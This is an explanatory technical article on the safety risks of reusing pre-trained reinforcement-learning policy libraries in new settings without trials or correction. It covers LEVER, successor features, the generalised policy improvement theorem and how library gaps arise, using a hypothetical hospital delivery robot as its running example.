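# Safety risks of reusing a library of pre-trained agents in new settings without interaction or correction

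## What does it mean to reuse trained agents without interaction?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Training produces a policy, a rule that maps what the agent observes to an action and is usually a neural network. Training can take an enormous number of attempts, so a policy that works is worth keeping. An organisation may build up a policy library, a fixed collection of trained policies together with descriptions, value estimates or logs of past behaviour. For a new task, engineers can select a policy from the library, or combine several, without further training or trials in the target setting (the new task and environment in which the policy will act). This is called inference-time reuse.

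Reuse saves time and money, but developers get no direct evidence of how the policy behaves in its new setting until they deploy it there.

### Illustration: the hospital robot

In a hypothetical example, a robot carries medicines, samples and post around a hospital. Its owner has three stored policies, all trained in the same old building. One takes the fastest route to a destination, another delivers as many parcels as it can in a shift, and the third avoids stairs. The hospital then opens a new building and moves the robot there, where nobody has ever driven it. The managers want the robot to deliver quickly, make many deliveries and avoid falling down stairs, but none of the policies was trained to do all three.

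### The decision process

The standard model of such a problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, define it by five ingredients, which for the robot come out roughly as follows:

- a set of states, each a full description of the situation at one moment (where the robot is, what it carries, who is standing in the corridor);
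- a set of actions, such as turning left, braking or calling the lift;
- the transition dynamics p(s′ | s, a), which give the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s;
- a reward for each transition, say one point when a parcel reaches its ward;
- a discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, which gives later rewards less weight.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and the route by which the robot got there adds nothing. What the agent tries to maximise is the expected return, where the return from time t is

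G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …

A one-point parcel that arrives a hundred steps from now adds about 0.37 to the return when γ = 0.99, but nothing when γ = 0, because then only the next reward counts.

The quantity that does most of the work in policy reuse is the action value,

Q^π(s, a) = E^π[G_t | S_t = s, A_t = a],

the return to expect from taking action a in state s and following policy π from then on. If these values are exact, a new policy that always takes the highest-valued action does at least as well as π. Generalised policy improvement (GPI) extends that result from one policy to a whole library.

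An action value depends on the policy, the reward and the dynamics. Suppose the stored value of cutting through the lift lobby is 4.1 under the fastest-route policy. That number is a forecast for the old building and the old reward. If only the reward changes, some methods can update the value with little computation, the best known being successor features. If the lobby in the new building opens onto a staircase, the stored value is wrong, and the error can't be detected from the number alone.

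### Libraries and the case for using them

Rosman, Hawasly and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Bayesian Policy Reuse*, use the term "policy library" for the collection of policies that an agent has from earlier, related tasks. Vitenko, Ibrahim and Amer-Yahia (2026), in *LEVER*, study a stricter version of the problem. Their library is fixed, each policy in it had its own training reward R_i, and the reward of the new task is a weighted sum of the old ones:

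R_new = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + w_nR_n.

LEVER takes a task description in ordinary language, splits it into subtasks, retrieves candidate policies whose descriptions match, and ranks them using stored data. If no single policy is enough, it merges the candidates' action values. For the robot, the weights in that merge would set how much speed, parcel count and distance from stairs each matter.

A library of policies can also be a single network, called a behavioural foundation model. It takes a task vector (a short list of numbers that encodes the goal) as an extra input and behaves as a different policy for each vector. According to *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026), such a model can retrieve a policy for a new reward immediately, without further policy learning or planning. Researchers call this zero-shot reinforcement learning. The network can produce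 far more behaviours than three stored policies can, but its contents are just as fixed once training ends.

Agents are usually reused because training a new policy for each task is too expensive. Jeen (2025), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, notes that agents typically need billions of interactions to solve hard problems, which would take hundreds of years to collect in the physical world. The data therefore has to come from a simulator, and an engineer can spend months or years making one accurate, even when the physics is known. Jeen treats it as a core assumption, not a finding, that perfect simulators are too expensive to build for most real problems. That assumption seems reasonable for places with many people, such as hospitals.

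Interaction can also be too dangerous. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) argue for learning from existing data when interaction is costly, dangerous or otherwise impractical. A robot that has to fall down the stairs to learn about them causes harm before it learns how to avoid it. Sometimes there is also no time to learn. Rosman and colleagues imagine a base station that sends drones after poachers who stay in the area only briefly, so a policy learnt from scratch would arrive too late.

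### Three meanings of "no interaction"

Papers on reuse describe their methods as working "without interaction", and the phrase covers at least three separate absences.

Reusing an agent without interaction can mean that nobody runs the policy in the target setting until it is doing the real job. Jeen calls this "zero practice shots". The engineers may still have plenty of information about the setting, such as a floor plan or logs from another machine that worked in the building. A behavioural foundation model in its usual form needs a sample of states, each labelled with its reward, to work out the task vector. Bagot, Lefort and Matignon (2026), in *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, point out that this sample is sometimes impossible to prepare. If the reward is direct feedback from a user, or depends on electricity prices, the agent has to act to find out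 what the task is.

The boundary between reuse with and without interaction is also slightly blurred. Vitenko and colleagues concede that some of their methods for combining policies need access to the environment's dynamics for offline evaluation. Anyone who has the dynamics can run the policy in a simulation, which is a kind of trial, although it does no real damage.

Reuse without interaction can also mean that the agent does not learn during deployment. Nothing that happens there changes the policy or the choice of policy. A hospital robot still reacts to what it observes, so it may brake if a nurse steps out of a doorway, but it cannot become more careful at a corner after ten near misses there.

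An agent can reuse frozen policies and still learn from interaction. In Bayesian policy reuse, the policies never change, but the agent tries one per episode and updates its belief about which of them suits the task. Bagot and colleagues also leave their network unchanged but revise the estimate of the task vector after every reward. Rosman and colleagues contrast Bayesian policy reuse with an older approach, published by Fernández and Veloso in 2006, in which the library only helps the agent explore while it learns a full new policy. The term "policy reuse" covers all three methods.

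Last, there may be no correction during deployment, meaning that no person or separate mechanism stops or replaces a bad action. Correction does not require the policy to learn. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety filter for a self-driving car that sits between the policy and the controls and lets through only actions that keep a minimum distance from other objects. A hospital could similarly use an emergency stop and have a porter walk behind the robot for the first month.

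| Approach | Trial in the target setting first | Learning during deployment | Correction during deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEVER (Vitenko and colleagues) | None | None | None |
| Behavioural foundation model, usual form | None, but needs states with known rewards | None | Not part of the method |
| The same model with online transfer (Bagot and colleagues) | No separate trial phase | Yes, about the task | Only through reward feedback |
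| Bayesian policy reuse (Rosman and colleagues) | Early episodes serve as trials | Yes, about which policy fits | Only by a switch of policy between episodes |
| Offline reinforcement learning | None, but needs logs from the setting | None | Not part of the method |
| Any policy behind a safety filter | Depends on the policy | Depends on the policy | Yes, automatic |

Offline reinforcement learning trains a new policy on a fixed dataset, so it is not inference-time reuse. It belongs in the comparison because it also lacks a trial, and because much of what researchers know about acting on old data comes from it. LEVER addresses the hardest case, in which all three things are missing.

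### Support and distribution shift

When nobody can gather new data, reuse depends on what the existing data contains. A library's support, or coverage, is the set of states and actions about which it holds any information. In LEVER, the support of a policy is the set of state–action pairs in its stored transitions. When Vitenko and colleagues merge action values, they use only the pairs recorded for every policy in the combination, so the usable support is the intersection of the individual supports. A pair missing from one policy's records is excluded even if the others have thousands of examples of it, and combining the policies differently cannot recover it.

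Distribution shift is a difference between the situations an agent meets in training and those it meets in use. That broad sense is common, and it hides a good deal. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, ask which part of the process changed, and they find five candidates. In the robot's case, each might look like this:

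- the initial states change, because the robot starts its shift from a basement bay;
- the observation mechanism changes, because glass walls confuse its sensors;
- the implementation of the policy changes, because a technician compresses the network to fit a cheaper chip;
- the transition dynamics change, because polished floors lengthen the braking distance;
- the reward changes, because the managers now want something else.

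Any of these can happen between training and deployment, or while the robot is in service, for instance when a contractor polishes the floors.

Wibowo and colleagues treat thin data as a data-coverage problem, not a shift. In a corridor of the old building that the robot's logs hardly cover, its estimates may be poor even though nothing in the building has changed. The distinction is useful because more logs from the old building would fix the thin coverage but do little about the polished floors.

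Most of the theory of reuse assumes that only the reward changes, which is the mildest case. Barreto and colleagues hold every other part of the MDP fixed, and all the policies in LEVER's formal setting share one environment. A "new task" in this theory therefore usually means new goals in a familiar environment, whereas the hospital robot faces new goals and an unfamiliar environment at the same time.

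### Two meanings of "unsafe"

García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define safe reinforcement learning as learning policies that maximise expected return where it is important to ensure "reasonable system performance and/or respect safety constraints". These are two rather different requirements, and the definition covers problems that involve either or both.

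A policy can be unsafe in the sense that its return is too low. This is how the word works in "safe policy improvement", a family of methods that try to guarantee, with high probability, that a new policy does not fall much below an existing baseline. Galesloot and colleagues write the condition as

Pr( ρ(π_new) ≥ ρ(π_base) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where ρ is the expected return in the true environment, ζ the shortfall that the user will accept and δ the permitted chance of failure. There is no mention of harm in the formula. As Galesloot and colleagues observe about one well-known method of this kind, the baseline's safety is an assumption, and the guarantee is only about doing roughly as well as the baseline or better.

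A policy can also be unsafe because it causes too much harm, whatever its return. To express this, researchers add a cost signal to the MDP, separate from the reward, and set a limit on it. In the constrained MDP that Kushwaha and colleagues survey, the agent maximises expected return subject to

J_c(π) = E^π[ c(s₀, a₀) + γc(s₁, a₁) + γ²c(s₂, a₂) + … ] ≤ d,

where c is the cost of each step and d the limit. A policy that meets the limit is called feasible. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same idea with an undiscounted total over an episode of fixed length.

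Both versions limit the average cost, so a policy can meet the limit and still occasionally cause harm. Suppose a robot's fall down the stairs has a cost of 1, everything else has a cost of 0, and the limit is 0.01 expected falls per shift, with no discounting. A policy under which the robot falls once in 200 shifts has an expected cost of 0.005 per shift, so it is feasible. Kushwaha and colleagues also describe a stricter limit that must hold at every step, and any policy under which the robot ever falls would violate it. Galesloot and colleagues instead set a minimum probability of reaching the goal without first entering an unsafe state.

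A policy can easily be unsafe in one of the two senses but not the other. A robot that never leaves its charging bay has zero cost but a return too low to be useful, and if it was supposed to bring insulin, the low return is itself a danger to patients. The fastest-route policy might have a very high return and still exceed the limit on falls.

Constraint violations can be counted as a penalty in the reward, so that a single number covers both safety and performance. Kushwaha and colleagues explain that the weight on this penalty determines how much extra reward makup for a violation. If a fall loses 50 points and each parcel earns one, a policy that delivers 60 extra parcels for every fall gets a higher total despite the falls. LEVER's experiments also combine safety and performance in this way. They use small grid worlds where contact with a hazard cell lowers the reward, and they measure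 policy quality by average return. A high average return therefore doesn't show how often the agent stepped on a hazard.

In the same paper's impact statement, Vitenko and colleagues warn that incomplete or biased policy collections may lead to suboptimal or unsafe decisions, especially when the policies are reused in new contexts. They add that without online interaction, the system is less able to adapt or correct its errors.

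## How is a policy chosen or combined without trying it, and what is guaranteed?

LEVER, the system behind that warning, has to turn a written instruction into a working policy using only stored files. It works in stages, each of which rules out options that later stages can't bring back.

### From an instruction to a policy

One of the instructions that Vitenko and colleagues use as an example is to find the fastest exit and collect as much gold as possible. LEVER handles it in four steps:

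1. **Splitting.** A small language model breaks the instruction into subtasks, here reaching the exit quickly and collecting the most gold. All subtasks count equally unless the user specifies otherwise.
2. **Retrieval.** Every library policy comes with a short text about its training objective and environment. LEVER converts these texts into vectors (lists of numbers that lie close together when the texts have similar meanings), does the same with each subtask, and shortlists the policies with the nearest vectors.
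3. **Ranking.** A learned predictor estimates each candidate's return from a numerical summary of its behaviour, which LEVER computes with a method called π2vec.
4. **Combination.** If no single policy is good enough, LEVER merges candidates for different subtasks into a new policy.

The last step can be more or less thorough. Suppose there are three subtasks with ten candidate policies each. The version that needs the least computation merges the top-ranked policy for each subtask, which gives one new policy. A middle version keeps the best three per subtask and merges all 27 combinations, and the most thorough version merges all 1,000. When there are several merged policies, the predictor scores them too, and LEVER returns the highest-scoring one.

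Retrieval compares one text with another, so LEVER will probably not find the third hospital policy if nobody wrote in its description that it avoids stairs, even if it avoids them well.

Equal weighting is also a safety problem. It makes the new reward the sum of the old ones, so how many parcels offset a fall depends on the rewards and penalties engineers chose when they trained each policy separately. An engineer who trains a policy only to avoid stairs has no reason to pick a penalty that makes sense next to a reward for parcels.

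### The rules for combining policies

LEVER's merging rule depends on the kind of policy in the library. The simplest kind is tabular, which means that the policy comes with a table of action values, one for each state and action. LEVER adds up the tables,

Q_new(s, a) = w₁Q₁(s, a) + w₂Q₂(s, a) + … + w_nQ_n(s, a),

and takes the action with the highest total.

This rule comes from *Model reusability in Reinforcement Learning* (Nikookar, Namazi Nia and colleagues, 2025), which proves that it is exact under two narrow conditions. The environment must be deterministic, so that an action in a given state always leads to the same next state, and the discount factor γ must be 0. An action's value is then its immediate reward, so adding values is the same as adding rewards. The merged policy therefore does as well as one trained from scratch on the new reward, even if the user gives the old rewards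 different positive weights.

The guarantee holds, but a policy with γ = 0 is based only on immediate rewards. If only the fall itself is penalized, such a policy gives a robot no reason to avoid driving to the top of the stairs. LEVER's test environments reduce this problem by giving rewards at every step, for example for getting closer to the exit.

When γ is above 0, the correct values for the new task satisfy

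Q_new(s, a) = w₁R₁(s, a) + … + w_nR_n(s, a) + γ max_{a′} Q_new(s′, a′).

Each value now depends on the values that come after it, so adding up tables no longer gives the answer. Nikookar and colleagues also give an exact method for this case, but prove that it may have to search an exponential number of paths. Vitenko and colleagues consider the full calculation impractical at scale. They test simply adding up the tables of policies trained with γ = 0.99, and state that the result is not guaranteed to be optimal.

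LEVER has different rules for neural networks. A deep Q-network (DQN) outputs a value for each action, and LEVER takes the action with the highest value from any of the networks:

π_new(s) = argmax_a max_i Q_i(s, a).

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a training method that produces a policy together with an estimate V_i(s) of the return to expect from a state, without separate values for the actions. In this case LEVER looks up which policy has the highest V_i in the current state and lets that policy act:

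π_new(s) = π_{i*}(s), where i* = argmax_i V_i(s).

Both rules draw on generalised policy improvement (GPI). GPI has a theorem, but the theorem requires the value of each old policy under the new reward, which LEVER's networks don't provide.

### Successor features

A policy trained to deliver parcels also has a value for any other task, such as avoiding stairs. This value is the return the policy would collect if engineers scored its behaviour by that task's reward. Successor features are a way to compute it without running the policy again.

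The method of Barreto and colleagues starts from features φ, which record events, and weights w, which express how much each event is worth in a particular task. The reward is the weighted sum

r(s, a, s′) = φ(s, a, s′) · w.

Putting this into the definition of the action value gives

Q^π(s, a) = E^π[φ_{t+1}·w + γφ_{t+2}·w + γ²φ_{t+3}·w + … | S_t = s, A_t = a].

The weights are the same at every step, so they can move outside the expectation:

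Q^π(s, a) = E^π[φ_{t+1} + γφ_{t+2} + γ²φ_{t+3} + … | S_t = s, A_t = a] · w = ψ^π(s, a) · w.

The vector of successor features, ψ^π(s, a), gives the expected discounted total of each event if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows π. It depends on the policy and the environment but not on the weights w. Ordinary reinforcement learning can estimate ψ because it obeys the same kind of recursive equation as an action value. For a new task, engineers only have to multiply the stored ψ by the new w.

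In a made-up example, the hospital robot is at a junction in its old building. It can cut through the lift lobby, which is close to the stairs, or take the long corridor. The two features count parcels delivered and close passes, which are times the robot comes within half a metre of the stairs. In training, the parcel policy earned one point per parcel, and the stair-avoiding policy lost one point per close pass. The new task gives one point per parcel and takes away two per close pass, so w = (1, −2).

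| Policy followed afterwards | Action now | Parcels (ψ₁) | Close passes (ψ₂) | Value for the new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel policy | Lobby | 9 | 4 | 9 − 8 = 1 |
| Parcel policy | Corridor | 6 | 1.5 | 6 − 3 = 3 |
| Stair-avoiding policy | Lobby | 5 | 1.5 | 5 − 3 = 2 |
| Stair-avoiding policy | Corridor | 5 | 0.5 | 5 − 1 = 4 |

GPI picks the action with the highest value in the last column, so the robot takes the corridor. At the next junction, GPI compares the values for that junction in the same way, and the highest value may come from the other policy.

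The features have to exist before the new task arrives. If nobody recorded close passes when building the library, there is no ψ₂ to multiply by −2, and the calculation leaves out the stairs. *Generalised Policy Improvement with Geometric Policy Composition* (2022) describes a method that doesn't need such a list of features. It uses models that predict which states a policy will visit, and these can be combined with a reward function to estimate the policy's value. The new reward still has to be known or learnt from data.

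### The GPI theorem

The theorem of Barreto and colleagues allows for errors in the values. Let Q̃^{π_i} be the estimated action values of the library policies on the new task, and let ε be the largest error in any of them:

|Q^{π_i}(s, a) − Q̃^{π_i}(s, a)| ≤ ε for every state, action and policy.

If π always takes an action with the highest estimate from any library policy, then for every state and action

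Q^π(s, a) ≥ max_i Q^{π_i}(s, a) − 2ε/(1 − γ).

With exact values ε is 0, and the combined policy is never worse than the best library policy, whatever state it starts from.

Suppose the robot takes the action with the highest value under any library policy, then keeps following the policy that gave that value. By definition, it does at least as well as it would under any single library policy. If it instead compares the policies again at each later state, it switches only when another policy has a higher value there, so switching never lowers its expected return. The combined policy can do better than every library policy when different policies are best in different states.

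If the value estimates can be off by up to ε, a single choice can lose up to 2ε in value, because the estimate for the chosen action may be ε too high while the estimate for the best action is ε too low. The robot can make such a mistake at every step, so its total discounted loss can be up to 2ε/(1 − γ).

This allowance can be very large. With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.1 and rewards between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 and the allowance is 2 × 0.1/0.01 = 20. If the best library policy would earn 70, the theorem guarantees at least 50. If the best would earn 15, it guarantees nothing, since no policy can earn less than 0. An error of 0.1 on a scale of 100 is one part in a thousand, which would be unusually accurate for a neural network. At ε = 0.5 the allowance is 100, and the theorem guarantees nothing, whatever the library.

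The loss should usually be smaller in practice, because the bound covers the case in which errors do as much harm as possible at every step. Barreto and colleagues point out that the same penalty applies to ordinary policy improvement with a single policy. But ε is the largest error over all states and actions, including ones the library has hardly any data on. Engineers who can't run the policies have no direct way to measure ε, so they can't calculate the guarantee for their own case.

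### No worse than the best policy in the library

The theorem compares the combined policy only with the policies in the library. If all three policies are dangerous, the combination may be dangerous too, and the theorem still holds. Even with exact values, if the best policy in the library has a return of −40 on the new task, the theorem guarantees only a return of at least −40.

*Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2018) gives an extreme example. Its agent walks around a virtual room in which each type of object has its own reward. If every training task penalises one type of object and has no positive rewards, the best policy in all of them is to stand still. The training rewards can still be combined into any new reward, including one that makes objects desirable, but GPI can only choose among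 policies that stand still. The paper leaves open how to choose a set of policies that works well across all tasks.

Some statements of the theorem, such as the one in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, require the new task's weights to be a combination of the training tasks' weights. The proof by Barreto and colleagues doesn't need this condition, as long as the values for the new task are correct. Meeting the condition also doesn't guarantee a useful library, since the standing-still library meets it and is useless.

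Good policies can also combine badly. *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (Hunt, Barreto and colleagues, 2019) studies tasks in which the best behaviour for the combination resembles neither of the old policies. In one of them, an agent moves around a plane with three target squares. The first square gives a reward of 1 in the first task and 0 in the second, and the second square does the reverse. The third square gives 0.75 in both. If the new reward is the average of the two, the third square gives 0.75 and the others only 0.5. The third square was not the best target in either old task, and GPI didn't take the agent there. The result was no worse than the old policies, as the theorem guarantees.

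A simulated robot arm had the same difficulty, but a simulated four-legged "ant" almost always reached the shared target under GPI. Hunt and colleagues fix this failure with a correction that measures how much two policies will disagree in future, but someone has to train it beforehand.

There is a second theorem by Barreto and colleagues that compares the combined policy with the best possible policy for the new task. If each library policy is optimal for its own training task, the shortfall is at most

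2/(1 − γ) × (φ_max × min_j ‖w_new − w_j‖ + ε),

where φ_max is the largest size of the feature vector and the next factor is the distance from the new weights to those of the nearest training task. This is closer to what a hospital would want to know, but the numbers are discouraging. The nearest training task to w = (1, −2) is the stair-avoiding one, with weights (0, −1), at a distance of about 1.41. With γ = 0.99, exact values and at most one event per step, the shortfall could be as much as 283. Returns on this task can only range from −200 to 100. The bound becomes useful when the library contains a policy for almost the same task.

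The 2018 paper extends this result to rewards that the features can't express, by adding a term for the mismatch. Barreto and colleagues tested this by giving the agent training tasks that couldn't represent some of the test rewards. Performance dropped in some cases, but usually not by much. An agent trained with only positive rewards also did well on test tasks with negative ones, where it had to avoid some objects. GPI can evidently do much better than its guarantees. However, that agent worked out the weights of each new task from rewards it received there, which a robot without trials can't do.

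### Expected return says nothing about cost

The theorem covers only expected return, so it accounts for harm only if the reward includes it, and only with the weight someone assigned to that harm.

Suppose the managers in the example deduct half a point per close pass instead of two. The lobby is now worth 9 − 2 = 7 under the parcel policy, more than any other entry in the table, so GPI sends the robot past the stairs. If the robot continues with the parcel policy, it will make four close passes on average (discounted). That would far exceed a safety limit of one, but the theorem would still hold, because the return is as high as the theorem requires.

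A combination of safe policies also isn't guaranteed to be safe. For example, one policy might drive a robot fast but only through wide corridors, while another takes a narrow passage beside the stairs but drives slowly there. Both are safe on their own. But GPI chooses an action separately in each state, so the second policy's values may lead the robot into the passage, and the first policy's values may then make it speed up. The theorem doesn't rule this out if the reward doesn't account for falls.

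Researchers have had to extend GPI to handle limits on harm. In *Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2022) set up the new task as a constrained MDP. Their algorithm estimates how heavily the new task must penalise harm to keep it within the limit, and uses that penalty when it combines the old policies. In simulations, their agent visited unsafe states less often than those of competing methods, but a hospital would still need to know how often it visited them.

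The theorem also assumes that the environment's dynamics are fixed and that the agent is the only decision-maker, so it does not cover a new building or people who change their behaviour around the robot.

### Why the theorem doesn't cover LEVER's neural networks

LEVER's DQN rule takes a maximum over policies and actions, as GPI does. But it uses the values Q_i that each network learnt for its own old reward, while the GPI theorem requires values for the new reward.

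At the junction, the parcel policy's old values are 9 for the lobby and 6 for the corridor, because only parcels counted. The stair-avoiding policy's old values are −1.5 for the lobby and −0.5 for the corridor, because only close passes counted. The highest of the four numbers is 9, so the robot goes through the lobby under the DQN rule. On the new task, the lobby is worth 1 under the parcel policy and 2 under the stair-avoiding policy, while the corridor is worth up to 4.

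The comparison isn't meaningful because the values are in different units. If an engineer had given ten points per parcel instead of one, the best parcel policy would behave the same, but its values would be ten times as high and it would win more comparisons. A policy whose reward contains only penalties has values of zero or less, so it loses to any policy with a positive value, which is especially bad for a safety policy. LEVER's own hazard objective consists at least partly of penalties.

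The PPO rule has the same flaw. It gives control to the policy with the highest state value, but each V_i is an estimate for an old reward. The rule would be reasonable if all the values were for the new task.

Vitenko and colleagues write that the deep-network rules "should be viewed as approximations", and Nikookar and colleagues likewise restrict their guarantee to value tables and linear functions. The DQN rule still gave returns close to those of training from scratch in some of LEVER's grid worlds, so a policy without a guarantee isn't necessarily bad. But a hospital can't cite the GPI theorem as a reason to trust such a policy.

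Adding up tables goes wrong in a different way when γ is above 0. The new reward is one times the parcel reward plus two times the stair-avoiding reward, so the lobby gets 9 + 2 × (−1.5) = 6, the corridor gets 6 + 2 × (−0.5) = 5, and the robot takes the lobby again. The total of 6 combines the parcel policy's deliveries with the stair-avoiding policy's close passes, but the robot can't follow both policies at once. Hunt and colleagues call this "compositional optimism". The sum never underestimates the best achievable value, and it overestimates most when the old policies conflict, as policies for speed and safety often do.

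There is a way to get the right values. The 2018 paper by Barreto and colleagues uses the old rewards themselves as features, which means storing every policy's value under every old reward. Three policies would need nine sets of values instead of three. Since LEVER's new reward is a weighted sum of the old ones, the value of each policy on the new task would follow from

Q_new^{π_i}(s, a) = w₁Q₁^{π_i}(s, a) + … + w_nQ_n^{π_i}(s, a),

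where Q_j^{π_i} is the value of policy i under old reward j. LEVER's library already stores reward functions and records of past behaviour, so it seems possible to estimate the missing values without new trials, at least where the records are good enough.

### Why taking a maximum favours overestimated values

Even with values for the right reward, GPI can choose a bad action because it picks the one with the highest estimated value, whether that estimate is accurate or too high. Barreto and colleagues mention in their appendix that an overestimated value may determine the action.

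Suppose one action is worth 10 and another is worth 7 because it is risky. The agent's estimate of each is off by 2, independently and with equal chance of being too high or too low. It therefore estimates the good action at 8 or 12 and the risky one at 5 or 9. It picks the risky action only when the estimates are 8 and 9, which happens a quarter of the time. Now add eight more risky actions, also worth 7. Whenever the agent estimates the good action at 8, it will almost certainly estimate at least one of the nine risky actions at 9. It now makes a risky choice nearly half the time, although none of the estimates has become less accurate.

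Estimation errors complicate the case for large libraries. Adding a policy can't lower GPI's guarantee when the values are exact, and it might raise it, but when the values contain errors, each policy brings another set of estimates, any of which may be too high. *Constrained GPI for Zero-Shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2022) discusses networks that predict successor features for tasks they were never trained on. These predictions can be far off when the new task is very different from the training tasks, for example when the agent trained to approach certain places and must now get away from them. Adding such predicted policies can make GPI perform worse than with the original policies alone.

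LEVER takes another maximum when it chooses the merged policy with the highest predicted return. Going from one candidate to 27 or 1,000 gives it more chances to find a good combination, but also more chances to find one whose predicted return is too high. In LEVER's grid worlds, the benefit was larger at first. Average returns rose quickly as the number of candidates grew, then levelled off.

As a remedy, Barreto and colleagues propose to keep updating whichever value determined the action. If the robot takes the lobby because of an inflated estimate and then gets a poor result, the update lowers the estimate. This needs new experience, so it can't be used with a fixed library.

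Kim and colleagues prove lower and upper bounds on the best achievable value for a new task and keep the value estimates between them, which requires no new experience. When the new reward is a positively weighted sum of old ones, the upper bound is the weighted sum of the old optimal values, the same overoptimistic total as before. The lower bound is the highest value any library policy achieves on the new task.

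If both hospital policies are optimal for their old rewards, the lobby must be worth between 2 and 6, and the corridor between 4 and 5. An estimate of 9 for the lobby is then wrong, and the method would cut it to 6. That is still more than the corridor can be worth, so the robot would go through the lobby anyway. The method gave much better results than ordinary GPI in three simulated environments, but its bounds depend on the stored values for the old tasks. If those are too high, so is the upper limit.

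## What happens when the library lacks a needed behaviour?

Bounds can limit a bad estimate, but for some actions the library has no estimate. A library gap is a behaviour required in the target setting, or a situation that arises there, that no library policy covers. Many gaps exist from the start because nobody trained a policy for that situation. LEVER can also create a gap when it merges policies, even if some of them cover the behaviour well.

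### How merging can remove the safe route

LEVER adds up action values only for the state–action pairs that every merged policy has recorded. If U_i is the set of pairs recorded for policy i, the shared support of n policies is

U_∩ = U₁ ∩ U₂ ∩ … ∩ U_n.

Adding a policy to the merge can therefore remove pairs but never add any.

In this example, a robot on a grid with two rows and three columns starts at the bottom left and has to reach a ward at the bottom right. The cell between them is the landing at the top of the stairs, and the robot loses 10 points if it drives onto it. The only safe route goes up to the top row, along it and back down. The table shows the recorded moves for each policy.

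| State and action | Stair-avoiding policy | Parcel policy | Fastest-route policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, right (onto the landing) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Landing, right (to the ward) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Start, up | Yes | Yes | No |
| Top left, right | Yes | Yes | No |
| Top middle, right | Yes | Yes | No |
| Top right, down (to the ward) | Yes | Yes | No |

If LEVER merges the first two policies, they share all six moves, and the penalty sends the robot up and around. If the instruction also asks for speed, LEVER adds the fastest-route policy, and only the first two moves are left. The merged table then has only one entry for the start, driving onto the landing. Raising the penalty to 1,000 points would change nothing, because the rule has no other action to compare with that one.

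Each merge contains one policy per subtask, so the problem gets worse as instructions get longer. Suppose an instruction has four subtasks and each policy has recorded 90% of all pairs. If the policies miss pairs independently, they share about 66% of the pairs, and a four-step detour stays intact only about 19% of the time. Policies trained in the same grid probably miss many of the same remote corners, which would make the loss smaller.

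In a state where the policies share no pairs, the rule as written gives no action. A programmer might fill the empty entries with zeros, but zero is higher than any penalty, so the robot would prefer actions the library has no information about.

The loss seems avoidable when γ = 0. If one policy has recorded where an action leads, LEVER could compute the other policies' missing values from their stored reward functions. It could then use every pair that at least one policy has recorded.

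That would not help when LEVER fails to retrieve a behaviour. The targeted strategy is the most exposed to these failures because it keeps only the top-ranked policy for each subtask. The hybrid strategy tries several candidates, so it might find another fast policy whose records include the detour.

### Immediate and later rewards

Even a complete set of records doesn't help if the merging rule ignores what happens later. Vitenko and colleagues call the case γ = 0 "support-limited" because the result depends only on which transitions the library contains. When γ is above 0, they say, merging also requires planning.

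Suppose the robot is carrying medicine and comes to a junction. In a side corridor, it can collect a sample worth one point, but a fire door locks behind it and the only way out is down the stairs, which carries a 20-point penalty. In the main corridor, it earns nothing for the first two moves, then ten points for delivering the medicine on the third.

| First move | Value with γ = 0 | Value with γ = 0.9 |
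|---|---|---|
| Side corridor | 1 | 1 |
| Main corridor | 0 | 0.9² × 10 = 8.1 |

With γ = 0, the robot turns into the side corridor. The stairs are two moves from the junction, so their penalty has no effect on the first choice. Once the robot is in the corridor, moving down the stairs has a value of −20 and pushing against a wall has a value of 0. The robot therefore stays where it is and never delivers the medicine. If the shared support contained only the move down the stairs, the robot would fall.

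The rewards for progress in LEVER's grid worlds help with this if they measure progress along the route the agent actually has to travel. If a progress reward measures straight-line distance instead, an agent keeps earning reward as it moves into a dead end that leads towards the ward.

With γ = 0.9 the robot takes the main corridor, provided that the library has recorded every move along it. The exact calculation passes values backwards from each state to the one before it. Vitenko and colleagues describe it as running over the union of the recorded transitions, so a move counts if at least one policy has recorded it. If no policy has recorded the second move in the main corridor, the ten points can't pass back to the junction, so the main corridor appears to be worth nothing and the robot takes the side corridor again. A gap can also hide a penalty further along, which makes a route look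 safer than it is.

### LEVER's experiments

Vitenko and colleagues tested LEVER in deterministic grid worlds of 8×8 and 16×16 cells, with five random layouts for each tabular configuration. The layouts contain an exit, gold, obstacles, hazards and a lever. The agent can always reach the exit without stepping on a hazard, whether it goes directly or by way of the lever. An episode ends when the agent reaches the exit, steps on a hazard or runs out of time. The reward for each new task is the sum of some of four base rewards, such as those for reaching the exit, collecting gold and avoiding hazards.

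The baseline was a policy trained from scratch on the summed reward for 10,000, 50,000 or 100,000 episodes. With γ = 0, the targeted and hybrid strategies used far less computation than the baseline and earned returns that were close to its returns and sometimes equal or higher. The exhaustive strategy occasionally earned even higher returns, but it often took longer than training from scratch when a task had several objectives.

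This is a good result for reuse that takes little compute, but the baseline also used γ = 0, so LEVER matched another policy trained only to maximise the next reward. A baseline trained to plan ahead would have been a harder test.

Performance got worse when Vitenko and colleagues applied the same rule to policies trained with γ = 0.99. With these policies, LEVER consistently fell short of an upper bound that they calculated by running every stored version of every policy on the new task. Neural-network policies also stayed below this bound, though the targeted DQN version came close in the larger grid.

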